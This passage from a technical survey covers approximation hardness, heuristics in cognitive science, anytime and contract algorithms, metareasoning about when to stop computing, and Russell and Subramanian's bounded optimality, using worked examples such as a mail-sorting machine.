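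Such distances cannot occur on a real map, where going through a third town never shortens a journey. With that restriction, Obiedkov derives a ratio of 2 in *Complexity Theory* (2026). The program first finds the shortest network that connects all the cities. This is no longer than the best tour, because removing one leg from a tour leaves a connected network. Travelling along every link twice visits every city, and skipping cities already visited doesn't lengthen the trip. If the distances are measured in straight lines on a plane, the problem has a PTAS. Whether a planner can have a guarantee therefore depends on a property of the distances that someone has to check.

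### Approximate Bayesian inference

A Bayesian network lists variables, shows which ones influence which, and specifies the probability of each variable's values given the variables that influence it. Inference means computing the probabilities of one variable's values after observing others. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating these probabilities is NP-hard.

A fast program that could estimate any such probability to within 0.49 could also solve an NP-complete problem quickly. This is a very low standard, since always answering 0.5 is off by at most 0.5. To find a setting that satisfies a logical formula with 50 variables, we let a fair coin set each variable and add one more variable that is true exactly when the formula is. We then ask for the probability that the first variable is true, given that the formula is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the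 real probability is above zero, so some setting that satisfies the formula makes the first variable true, and we fix it as true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below one, and we fix the variable as false. We repeat this for each remaining variable, also conditioning on the values already fixed. After 50 questions we have a complete setting, which satisfies the formula if any setting does. So if P ≠ NP, no fast program without random choices can estimate these probabilities to within 0.49. Ruling out randomized programs requires the stronger assumption that random choices don't make NP-complete problems easy.

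A reasoner may need only a good action, not a probability. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies a decision maker who sees a signal and knows the process that generates it, but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. Suppose a doctor values treating at 10 if the patient is ill and 6 if not, and waiting at 2 if the patient is ill and 10 if not. Always treating, whatever the test result, achieves at least 60% of the best value in either state. Liu proves that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 60% after every signal for all signal-generating processes, even if only two signals are possible.

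| Guarantee | When a polynomial-time method exists | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The best action after every signal | Only if one action is best in every state | P ≠ PP |
| A given share of the best expected value after every signal | Only if one fixed action achieves that share in every state | P ≠ NP |
| A given share of the best expected value on average over signals | Only if ignoring the signal achieves that share of what full knowledge of the state would bring | BPP ≠ SZK |

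If half the patients are ill, a doctor who treats everyone averages 8 and a doctor with full knowledge would average 10, so the doctor's limit in the last row is 80%. PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all settings of a formula's variables satisfy it, and P ≠ PP follows from P ≠ NP. BPP contains the problems that randomized programs solve quickly with a small chance of error, and SZK includes the problem of telling whether two random processes produce nearly the same outputs or very different ones. BPP ≠ SZK is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, so the last result is the least secure.

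The average-case limit also has an exception when the number of possible signals is at most polynomial. The decision maker can then simulate the process many times in each state and count how often each signal appears. Liu proves that this method gets arbitrarily close to the best average with any fixed level of confidence.

### Approximation as a model of satisficing

Besold and Robere propose APX as the formal counterpart of satisficing because their Tractable AGI thesis requires exact answers, which people who satisfice don't give. They also propose a wider class, the fixed-parameter approximable problems, which combines a ratio with a small parameter. For a problem in this class, an algorithm with a time limit of *f*(*k*) · *n*ᶜ either correctly reports that no solution has a value of *k* or less, or returns one with a value of at most *g*(*k*), where *g* is a fixed computable function.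 The class includes every fixed-parameter tractable problem, with *g*(*k*) = *k*, and every minimization problem with a constant ratio *r*, with *g*(*k*) = *r* · *k*. For the database with *k* = 10, deleting both sides of each contradiction gives *g*(*k*) = 20.

They rejected approximation schemes as a model because a scheme can get as close to the optimum as the user wishes, while people in experiments usually stop improving at a fairly definite level. A constant approximation ratio can represent such a level.

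Membership in APX is still only a loose match for "good enough". The class includes every problem with an approximation scheme, but also a problem whose best achievable ratio is 1,000, which few people would call good enough. Simon's satisficer also compares an option with a level set beforehand, not with a fraction of an unknown optimum.

Besold and Robere applied their approach to Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection (HDTP), a system for making analogies. According to Besold's (2019) *Symbolic models and computational properties of constructive reasoning in cognition and creativity*, HDTP represents two domains in logic and finds the structure they share by a restricted form of anti-unification, which substitutes variables for the parts where two expressions differ. From "the sun is heavier than the planet" and "the nucleus is heavier than the electron", it produces "X is heavier than Y",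 which pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. From "the planet circles the sun", HDTP can then infer that the electron circles the nucleus. Variables can also stand for relations, and HDTP must sometimes reorder a relation's terms to find a match, as when one domain has "the sun attracts the planet" and the other "the electron is drawn to the nucleus".

In 2012 they proved that the hardness depends on which of these operations HDTP may use.

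- If it may only rename variables and replace them with particular symbols, finding a suitable generalization takes polynomial time.
- If it may also reorder terms, the problem is NP-complete. It is also W[1]-hard when the parameters are the number of relation variables required and the number of reorderings allowed. This is strong evidence that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable for them, on an assumption (FPT ≠ W[1]) that plays the same part here as P ≠ NP.
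- The version with reordering is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameters are the number of reorderings, the number of terms a relation can take and the number of subexpressions in the input. The last of these grows with the length of the descriptions, so the result helps only with short ones.
- If HDTP may insert extra terms as well, the problem is again NP-complete, and W[1]-hard even when the number of insertions is a further parameter.

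Their 2013 paper, *When Almost Is Not Even Close*, showed that unless P = NP, the optimization version with reordering has no polynomial-time constant-factor approximation and so lies outside APX. By their own standard, HDTP needs further restrictions before it can serve as a model of how people make analogies.

### Do heuristics avoid the problem?

In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) argue that an intractable theory isn't rescued by the common reply that minds use heuristics, which are quick and needn't be exact. Suppose a psychologist claims that people compute some NP-hard function *f* using a fast heuristic *H*. If P ≠ NP, *H* must differ from *f* on some inputs. The two claims predict different behaviour for those inputs, so *H* cannot explain how people compute *f*. If *H* does describe people correctly, they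 compute a different function, and the psychologist should say which.

They then consider several ways out. One is that *H* is rarely wrong. It must still be wrong on infinitely many inputs, though these could be a tiny fraction of all inputs. If there were only finitely many, a program could store the right answers to them in a table and would then be both exact and fast. Another is that people have several heuristics, at least one of which is right on any given input. If a program could quickly pick out the right answer, it could run them all and solve the problem. For a knapsack, it would keep the most valuable packing.

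Their answer to the defence that *H* comes close to *f* measures closeness by the form of the answer. Suppose a fast heuristic always returned a packing of 100 items that differed from a best one in at most three places. Only 166,751 selections lie within three changes of any given one, so a program could check them all and find the optimum. No such heuristic can therefore exist unless P = NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that intractable functions cannot be tractably approximated, but that holds only for this kind of closeness. Closeness in value is different. A and D share no items with B and C but are worth 68% as much, and the rounding scheme gets as close to the best value as the user likes. Engineers usually set their standard by value, and heuristics can provably meet such a standard for the knapsack problem.

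One recommendation is to revise the theory instead of adding a heuristic to it, and then prove that the revision helps. Lowering the standard may not be enough, because reaching a threshold can be as hard in problems about clauses as in knapsack problems. Restricting the input sometimes works without lowering the quality of the answer. For example, if every clause has at most two variables, a program can decide in polynomial time whether all the clauses can be true at once.

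Researchers in the fast-and-frugal school, led by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, reject the idea that heuristics are second-best substitutes for optimal computation. Gigerenzer and Brighton made this case in *Homo Heuristicus* in 2009, before the criticism above appeared in this form. One of their examples is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two cities is larger. It goes through cues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has a major-league football team, stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, and ignores the rest. In 20 studies it used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for multiple regression, and predicted new cases more accurately. Regression fitted the known data better but picked up patterns that didn't recur.

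This position avoids the inconsistency because the heuristic itself is the theory of what people compute. Van Rooij and colleagues credit Gigerenzer with making the right kind of revision, but say he had not yet fully specified the new function or shown it to be tractable. The 20 studies report average accuracy on chosen tasks, so they don't guarantee the accuracy of any particular answer.

A further difficulty is choosing the heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, model an environment as a list of situations, each with some events present and some actions that would be satisfactory. A toolbox contains simple decision trees and a selector that chooses among them. Its score is the fraction of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. Finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a given score is NP-hard, whichever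 fixed score above zero one requires. It remains hard if

- a good enough toolbox is certain to exist,
- there are only two actions and one tree, or
- the environment changes by a single event, situation or action at a time, starting from one for which the toolbox already works.

The last result is evidence against the idea that evolution could adapt a toolbox gradually. A small change in the environment may require rebuilding the whole toolbox, and a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck.

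A defender of the toolbox might say that evolution was lucky. Rich and colleagues respond that luck doesn't explain a good toolbox any more than it explains a hundred tails in a row, and that random search doesn't help in general under the usual assumption that P = BPP. A defender might also cite experiments in which heuristics work well. Rich and colleagues object that researchers chose both the heuristics and the tasks, so the experiments show that good pairings exist but not how an adaptive process finds them. If defenders argue that worst cases may never arise in nature, Rich and colleagues reply that they should identify the features of real environments that exclude those cases. Their 2020 paper adds that the older picture of a mind that maximizes expected utility has the opposite problem, since such a mind would be tractable to evolve but intractable to run.

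The difficulty of finding a good toolbox is less of a problem for a designer than for a theory of evolution. A designer who finds one by luck or insight can verify it quickly by scoring it on a list of situations, and needs to succeed only in the environment at hand.

### How close people come

Yadav, the economist Peter Bossaerts and colleagues tested whether approximation classes predict human performance. In their experiment, 24 people each attempted 72 problems, 24 of each of three types. Each problem had ten cities and a 90-second limit. In the constrained shortest-path problem, participants looked for the quickest route between two cities within a budget. The other two types were travelling salesman problems, one with straight-line distances and one with random distances. Participants earned up to $1 per problem, depending on how close they came to the optimum, plus $8 for taking part.

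| Problem | Approximation class | Average share of optimum | Lowest share | Optimal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained shortest path | FPTAS | 87% | 21% | 56% |
| Travelling salesman, straight-line distances | PTAS | 83% | 51% | 4% |
| Travelling salesman, random distances | No constant ratio | 69% | 17% | 4% |

The share is the optimal time or length divided by the participant's. The averages fall in the order the theory predicts, and participants clicked more and took longer on both salesman problems than on the shortest-path problem. Yadav and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume people's heuristics come close to the optimum, and that the type of problem predicts how close they come. The spread from 69% to 87% also means that a cut-off for human satisficing, of the kind Besold and Robere had in mind, would have to vary with the problem.

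The link to complexity theory is weaker than the ordering suggests. Approximation classes concern how the worst case grows as problems get larger, but these problems had only ten cities, and a computer can check all 181,440 tours in a moment. In 19 of the 24 cases, the best shortest-path answer visited only three cities, while every tour had to include all ten. Participants also saw the cities in scrambled positions, so they couldn't use the geometry that makes the straight-line version easier for an algorithm.

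Yadav and colleagues suggest that people's varied methods make average performance resemble the worst case, and support this with a comparison. Choosing tours at random would score 55% with straight-line distances and 37% with random ones, so any method would tend to score lower in the second case. Participants closed about 61% of the gap between random choice and the optimum in the first case and 51% in the second. This difference is smaller than the difference in raw scores, part of which therefore comes from the spread of tour lengths.

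These figures exclude the 104 of 1,728 attempts (6%) in which participants ran out of time. Among the remaining attempts, one shortest-path answer achieved only 21% of the optimum, although an algorithm can guarantee any share below 100% for this type of problem.

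## Algorithms that improve with time, and when to stop them

An approximation scheme for knapsacks must be given the permitted error before it starts, and that error determines how long it runs. This suits a user who knows the deadline. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) considered a robot that doesn't know how long it will have. Someone behind a partition puts objects on a conveyor belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it. Dean and Boddy argued that even polynomial running time is not enough for such tasks, because a right answer that comes too late is as bad as no answer.

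They proposed building planners from what they called anytime algorithms. A user can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any moment and get its best answer so far. The answers improve with time in some regular way, and pausing and resuming the program adds almost no overhead. Exhaustive search for a knapsack packing becomes an anytime algorithm if it starts with the empty knapsack and remembers the best packing it has found. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder problem of controlling a system that combines several such algorithms.

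### Performance profiles

Interrupting the program makes it halt on time, so only the quality of the answer is uncertain. A performance profile maps running time to quality. The table gives two profiles for a program that checks the 16 sets of the four-item knapsack in random order.

| Sets checked | Average value of the best packing so far | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.0 | 0 |
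| 8 | 38.6 | 0 |
| 12 | 43.1 | 25 |
| 16 | 47 | 47 |

Only the last column shows guaranteed values. After eight checks the program usually has a good packing, but those eight sets may be the seven that don't fit and the empty one. If the program begins with the shortcut's packing, A and D, the guaranteed value starts at 32 and stays there until the program has checked every set.

Engineers usually get a profile by running the program on sample inputs and averaging the results. Such a profile describes only average quality, so a guarantee requires proving the worst-case profile.

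The shape of the profile also matters. Dean and Boddy distinguished programs that produce nothing until a certain time and then a finished answer, programs that improve at a steady rate, and programs with diminishing returns, where each extra second adds less than the one before. With diminishing returns, a robot with several objects to classify can divide its time well by working backwards from the last deadline in small slices, giving each slice to whichever object would gain most from it. Dean and Boddy showed that this method gets as close as desired to the best division if the slices are short enough.

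### Running for 1, 2, 4 and 8 units

Many algorithms need their time limit set in advance. Russell and Zilberstein called these contract algorithms in *Composing Real-Time Systems* (1991). The knapsack scheme is a contract algorithm that takes about 1,000,000/ε updates for 100 items, where ε is the error, so a program that can make 20 million updates can set ε to 5%. Halfway through, it has considered only half the items, and the guarantee does not yet hold.

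Russell and Zilberstein made a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with allotments of 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on. These runs end at times 1, 3, 7 and 15. If an interruption comes just before time 15, the 8-unit run is unfinished, so the program returns the result of the 4-unit run. If the interruption time had been known in advance, the program could have made a single run of almost 15 units, almost 3.75 times as long as the 4-unit run.

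| Interrupted just before time | Longest finished run | Time divided by that run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

These are the worst moments to interrupt, because the program has nearly finished a run but does not yet have its result. In general, the run of length 2ᵏ ends at time 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, and until then the longest finished run has length 2ᵏ⁻¹. The ratio of these two numbers is 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 4 but never reaches it. So once the first run has finished, the program always has the result of a run at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time. If a user interrupts the knapsack program after 80 million updates, it has completed a run of at least 20 million, and the error is at most 5%. A single run planned for 80 million would have guaranteed an error of at most 1.25%.

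Doubling the run length each time is the best choice. If each run is *b* times as long as the last, the same calculation gives a limit of *b*²/(*b* − 1), which is 4 for *b* = 2 and 4.5 for both 1.5 and 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no sequence of runs on one processor can give a limit below 4. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, gave a proof for any number of processors. For one processor, it goes as follows.

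1. Let *S*ₖ be the time at which run *k* ends, and let *r* be the ratio that the schedule guarantees. We can assume that each run is longer than the last, since a shorter one would be wasted.
2. Just before run *k* + 1 ends, the longest finished run is run *k*, with length *S*ₖ − *S*ₖ₋₁. Hence *S*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *r*(*S*ₖ − *S*ₖ₋₁).
3. Write *p*ₖ for *S*ₖ₊₁/*S*ₖ, the factor by which the total time grows. Dividing by *S*ₖ gives *p*ₖ ≤ *r*(1 − 1/*p*ₖ₋₁).
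4. If the growth factor ever fails to fall, so that *p*ₖ₋₁ ≤ *p*ₖ, then *r* ≥ *p*²/(*p* − 1) for *p* = *p*ₖ. If it falls at every step, it approaches a limit, and the inequality holds with that limit as *p*.
5. Since *p*² − 4(*p* − 1) = (*p* − 2)² is never negative, *p*²/(*p* − 1) is at least 4, and so is *r*.

*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) interprets the ratio as the processor speedup needed to offset the loss from being interruptible. On a processor four times as fast, the repeated runs do as well as a single run planned for a known deadline. Adding processors lowers the ratio. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best ratio on *m* processors is (*m* + 1)^((*m* + 1)/*m*)/*m*, or about 2.6 on two and 1.87 on four.

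A forecast of the interruption time can also help. A program can scale its runs so that one ends exactly at the forecast time. That run takes up about half the elapsed time, so the ratio is about 2 if the forecast is right, and it is still at most 4 if the forecast is wrong. But if the interruption comes a moment early, the last run is unfinished and the ratio is back near 4. In *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) proved that every schedule with both guarantees has this weakness. A designer can avoid it by aiming to finish 10% early, which raises the ratio for a correct forecast to about 2.2. Angelopoulos and colleagues also showed that when the forecast is a probability distribution over times, a schedule can achieve an average ratio of about 2.77 while keeping the limit of 4, and that no schedule can guarantee a lower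 average for every distribution.

### A search that knows how good its answer is

The factor of four compares running times, so it yields a quality guarantee only if the contract algorithm already has one, as the knapsack scheme does. In 2003, Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun introduced Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*), a route-finding method that attaches a worst-case ratio to every answer it returns.

It builds on A*, a standard search for the shortest route. For each state *s*, A* records *g*(*s*), the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to *s*, and uses *h*(*s*), an estimate of the distance from *s* to the goal. It keeps a list of states to explore, repeatedly takes the one with the lowest *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*), and updates *g* for that state's neighbours. If *h* never overestimates, the route A* returns is the shortest.

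Multiplying *h* by a factor *w* above 1 makes the search head more directly for the goal. It usually finishes much sooner, and the route costs at most *w* times the optimum. To see why, note that until the search ends, its list contains some state *s* on a cheapest route that it has already reached as cheaply as possible. The priority of *s* satisfies

*g*(*s*) + *w* · *h*(*s*) ≤ *w* · (*g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)) ≤ *w* · OPT.

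The search finishes only when the route to the goal costs no more than the lowest priority on the list, so that route costs at most *w* · OPT.

Running the search with *w* = 2.5, then 1.5, then 1 would make it an anytime algorithm, but each search would repeat most of the work of the one before. Anytime Repairing A* reduces this repetition by keeping the costs from earlier searches. With each new *w*, it explores only states whose recorded cost has fallen since it last explored them, and it explores each at most once. Likhachev and colleagues proved that the solution's cost is still at most *w* times the optimum. In their small grid example, the second search explored one cell, where a fresh search would have explored 15. The three searches explored 23 cells in total, compared with 20 for a single search with *w* = 1.

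The guaranteed ratio tightens whenever *w* falls, and it can be smaller than *w*. Any better route than the current one must pass through a state the search still has to explore, so the lowest *g* + *h* among those states is a lower limit on its cost. If the current route has a cost of 60 and that limit is 50, the route is within 1.2 times the optimum, even if *w* is still 1.5. The program reports the smaller of *w* and this ratio.

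In a simulation of a robot arm with six joints and more than three billion states, the first answer took about 0.05 seconds and had a ratio of 3. A search for the optimum ran out of memory. When moving some joints was penalized more than moving others, the estimate *h* was less informative and the search was harder. Starting from *w* = 10, Anytime Repairing A* reached a ratio of 4.5 in 11.7 seconds, while repeated A* searches took 27.4 minutes. After half an hour, Anytime Repairing A* had only reduced the ratio to 3.92.

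So after the first answer the user always knows the ratio, but not when it will reach a given level. Exploring each state at most once limits the wait for the first answer, but with three billion states that limit is not much use. The proof also requires that *h* never exceed the cost of a step plus the estimate at the next state, and whoever supplies *h* must ensure this. The map may also change, and *Anytime Search in Dynamic Graphs* (Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues, 2008) extended the method to repair its route when that happens.

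### Weighing quality against time

A user who knows that a route is within 1.2 times the optimum still has to decide whether a better one is worth the wait. If the loss from waiting can be measured in the same units as quality, the best moment to stop is when quality minus that loss is highest. Suppose quality after *t* steps is 1 − 2⁻ᵗ and each step of waiting subtracts 0.05. The fourth step adds 0.0625 to quality and the fifth adds only 0.03125, so it is best to stop after the fourth.

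| Steps | Quality | Gain from the last step | Cost so far | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.20 | 0.7375 |
| 5 | 0.96875 | 0.03125 | 0.25 | 0.719 |

The program should stop after four steps, because the fifth would add about 0.031 to quality but incur a time penalty of 0.05. This one-step comparison is enough here because returns diminish, so if the fifth step isn't worth taking, no later one is. With other profiles the comparison can fail badly. If quality is 0 for the first two steps and 1 from the third onwards, the first step adds nothing, so the rule stops the program immediately at quality 0, although three steps would have a net value of 0.85.

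The rule also assumes that the program gets no information about its own progress. Suppose 1 − 2⁻ᵗ is an average, and each step has an even chance of finding an answer worth 1. A program that always stops after four steps then has no answer one time in 16. It does better if it stops only when it finds an answer, because until then each further step adds 0.5 to the expected value and subtracts 0.05. This takes two steps on average and has an expected net value of 0.9. But the program no longer has a time bound, and about one run in a thousand lasts more than ten steps.

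*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes reasoning as asking what to do, and metareasoning as asking how to decide what to do. In the theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all that computing. A program should stop when no computation has a positive value. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same weighing to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, and rules for stopping a language model's reasoning early use a similar idea.

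### The cost of deciding whether to think

Working out the value of the next computation is itself a computation, so a program that does this before every step uses time on it. The program could also compute whether working out that value is worth the time, then whether this second computation is worth the time, and so on without end.

Even the first level can lower the net value. In the example with diminishing returns, suppose that checking whether to continue adds a penalty of 0.02 per step. The total penalty for a step and its check is then 0.07, so the program does best by stopping after three steps, with a net value of 0.665. If the designer had worked out beforehand that four steps are best and set a counter, the program would have achieved 0.7375.

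Dean and Boddy left scheduling time out of their calculations because they showed that their scheduling rule is simple, which makes the time negligible if the robot expects only a few events. That justification depends on thinking time having diminishing returns. Suppose instead that a program has ten seconds and four questions, which take 6, 5, 5 and 1 seconds and are worth 30, 24, 23 and 2, with nothing for a partial answer. Choosing which questions to think about is now the knapsack problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that dividing time among anytime algorithms is NP-complete in general. They also showed that dividing time among evaluations of an agent's possible actions is NP-hard, even when each evaluation is extremely simple.

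The regress has to end at some rule that the program follows without first computing whether to follow it. A designer can choose a rule that takes little computation, such as looking only one computation ahead, or work out the policy before the program runs. Bounded optimality compares whole programs, including the time they spend deciding.

### When optimal deliberation ends

Suppose that the program follows the best possible policy and that working out the policy costs nothing. Does it always stop? Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, answered this for a program that has to choose one of several actions, each with a value between 0 and 1. Before choosing, it can run simulations to learn about the actions, at a cost of *c* each. If *N* is the number of simulations under the best policy, then

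E[*N*] ≤ (expected value with perfect information − expected value of acting now)/*c*.

Simulations cannot raise the expected value of the final choice above what perfect information would give. The best policy must also do at least as well as acting at once, even after subtracting *c* for each simulation. Its expected number of simulations is therefore at most the expected gain from perfect information divided by *c*. Because this limit is finite, the best policy stops with probability one.

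That guarantee holds only on average, and Hay and colleagues gave an example in which the number of simulations has no fixed limit. A program must choose between two actions. One succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability, and the program can simulate it before choosing. Each simulated success doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each failure halves them, so the decision depends only on the number of successes minus failures. If each simulation deducts 0.005 from the payoff, the best policy is to continue until this difference reaches 2 or −2.

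A success and a failure cancel out and return the program to its starting point, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now. Each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of cancelling out (Hay and colleagues write 1/3, but the numbers in their example give 4/9). Runs therefore average only 3.6 simulations, but 1.7% take more than ten, and no limit covers them all. After 18 simulations the program has spent 0.09, while even certainty about the second action would have been worth only 0.083. If the evidence is level, the program should still continue, because it cannot recover what it has spent.

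The policy does not guarantee a good choice either. When it stops, the odds favor its choice by four to one, so it picks the worse action one time in five. At this price, the extra evidence needed to do better is not worth gathering.

A fixed limit does exist in a closely related case, where one action succeeds with a known probability λ and the other's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy runs at most λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 simulations, which is never more than 1/(4*c*) − 3, or 22 when *c* = 0.01. After *n* simulations, one more can improve the expected choice by at most λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3), because each new result shifts the estimate less than the one before. Once this bound falls below *c* it stays below, so no sequence of further simulations is worth running. The earlier example has no such limit because it allows only two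 possible success rates, and whenever the evidence is evenly balanced between them, the next simulation is as informative as the first.

The limit also makes it possible to avoid the regress. With at most 22 simulations, there are only 276 possible combinations of success and failure counts. A designer can compute a table of the best decision for each one beforehand, so the program only has to look up its next step at run time. The time to build the table grows with 1/*c*², so the method suits cases where simulations take a lot of computation or the decision is important.

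Looking only one simulation ahead takes less computation, but it tends to stop too early. Hay and colleagues proved that this short-sighted rule never continues when the best policy would stop. In the example with two possible success rates, the rule stops after one success because a single failure would only balance the evidence, which wouldn't justify changing the choice. It ignores the possibility that two failures in a row would justify a change. Hay and colleagues' compromise considers any number of further simulations, but of only one action at a time. It did clearly better than the short-sighted rule in tests with 25 actions.

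They also tried a rougher rule in the game of Go, where the probabilities that the theory needs are unavailable. Their program estimated an upper limit on the value of another simulation, stopped when this estimate fell below a threshold they had tuned by experiment, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against a standard search method.

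The designer can guarantee that any of these policies halts in bounded time by adding a deadline. In the example without a fixed limit, only about three runs in 10,000 go beyond 20 simulations. Stopping them there lowers the expected net value by only about 0.00001.

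## Optimality for a limited machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines bounded optimality exactly. Under this definition, a program is bounded-optimal for a machine and an environment if no other program that the machine can run does better in that environment. The definition also counts the time a program spends deciding when to stop.

### Agents, programs and machines

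The definition has four ingredients.

- An environment has a set of states, one of which is the starting state. One rule fixes the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and another fixes what the agent perceives in each state.
- An agent function assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. Doing nothing counts as an action. The function is only a description of behaviour, and perhaps no machine can produce it.
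- An agent program is a text that a machine can run.
- A machine runs the program one time step at a time. In each step it executes a finite number of instructions, which turn the program's internal state and the latest percept into a new internal state and an action.

Let V(*f*, *E*) be the value of the history that an agent function *f* brings about in environment *E*, and V(*l*, *M*, *E*) the value of the history that results from running program *l* on machine *M*. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, these are expected values. There are then two optima:

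*f*ₒₚₜ = the agent function *f* with the highest V(*f*, *E*)

*l*ₒₚₜ = the program *l*, among those *M* can run, with the highest V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

The first describes a perfectly rational agent and the second a bounded-optimal one.

In tournament chess on an ordinary computer, the best agent function always makes the ideal move on time. A programmer might try to produce it by searching every line of play to the end of the game. That program would find the ideal move if it had unlimited time, a property that Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. On the real machine, it runs out of time before it moves, so the agent function it actually produces makes no moves and loses. A bounded-optimal program, by contrast, certainly exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold a finite number of different programs (2 to the power 2²⁶, a number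 with about 20 million digits), so at least one of them has the best expected results.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a much simpler machine. A camera photographs the address on a letter, and the machine must send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives, or the letters jam. The program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes, each with a known run time and quality. When a signal indicates that the next letter is coming, the machine immediately acts on the best reading it has finished. Every sequence can start by marking the letter for a reject bin, which takes no time and provides a fallback answer, so the letters never jam.

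Suppose a quick reader takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, a slow reader takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A correctly sorted letter counts as 1 and any other as 0.

| Program | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick reader | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Slow reader | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
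| Quick, then slow | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Slow, then quick | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |

The third program is the best. It has only the quick reading if the next letter comes between 2 and 8 seconds, and both readings if the letter comes later.

A sequence helps only because the deadline is uncertain. Russell and Subramanian proved that with a known deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a deadline of 7 seconds, the slow reader alone scores 0.9, while running both takes 8 seconds and scores 0.6. If the score instead falls by a fixed amount per second, the best program again runs a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after that deduction.

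For uncertain deadlines, their theorem gives a method for computing the best sequence. Let P(*t*) be the probability that the deadline comes by time *t*. Suppose a sequence ends with a procedure of quality *q*ₖ, and we add a better one, of quality *q*ᵢ, that finishes at time *t*. The expected value rises by

(*q*ᵢ − *q*ₖ) · (1 − P(*t*)),

because the improvement matters only if the deadline comes later than *t*. In the example, the slow reader adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the quick reader's 0.48. The method fills in a table with the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure *i* at time *t*, and builds each entry from earlier ones. It can ignore every sequence in which a worse procedure follows a better one, since dropping the worse one loses nothing and lets the rest finish sooner. The work is of the order of *n*² · *L* steps for *n* procedures with a total run time of *L*. For 40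 networks that take 1 to 40 seconds, that is about 1.3 million steps, while there are about 10¹² possible selections.

In simulations with 40 such networks, sorting worked best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Making the arrival times more variable hardly affected the sequence's performance but hurt the single network's.

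The qualities have to be estimated from tests, so they contain errors. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best procedure with the same run time, and each quality estimate is within η of the true value, the resulting program is within ε + 2η of the optimum. The estimation error counts twice because the method may overestimate the quality of the sequence it picks and underestimate the quality of a better one. With enough training letters, both conditions hold with high probability, provided that later letters resemble the training letters.

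A bounded-optimal program may not be good enough. The best program for the two readers sorts 54% of letters correctly, and one time in five it has no reading. If the post office requires 80%, the theorem proves that no sequence of these readers on this machine can reach that standard. The post office must then buy a faster machine, find better readers or lower its standard.

### Allowing for a faster machine

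Strict optimality is fragile, since a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors in running time, and Russell and Subramanian did the same for agents. Let V\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* achieves on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* > *n*₀,

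V\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ V\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*),

where *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast. In other words, a faster machine would make up for whatever the program lacks. Algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as possible are a special case, in which the only aim is a correct answer as early as possible.

This weaker property allows one program to serve for every deadline. The designer takes the best program for each of the known deadlines 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs them one after another. As with contract algorithms, a machine four times as fast makes up for the interrupted and repeated runs. With the two readers, the schedule runs nothing for deadline 1, the quick reader for deadlines 2 and 4, and the slow reader for deadline 8. On the faster machine, it finishes a quick reading after 0.5 seconds and a slow one after 2.5 seconds. No program on the original machine can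 produce these before 2 and 6 seconds, so the schedule does at least as well whenever the deadline comes. If the programs for known deadlines are themselves only asymptotically optimal, with a constant of up to *k*, the factor becomes 4*k*.

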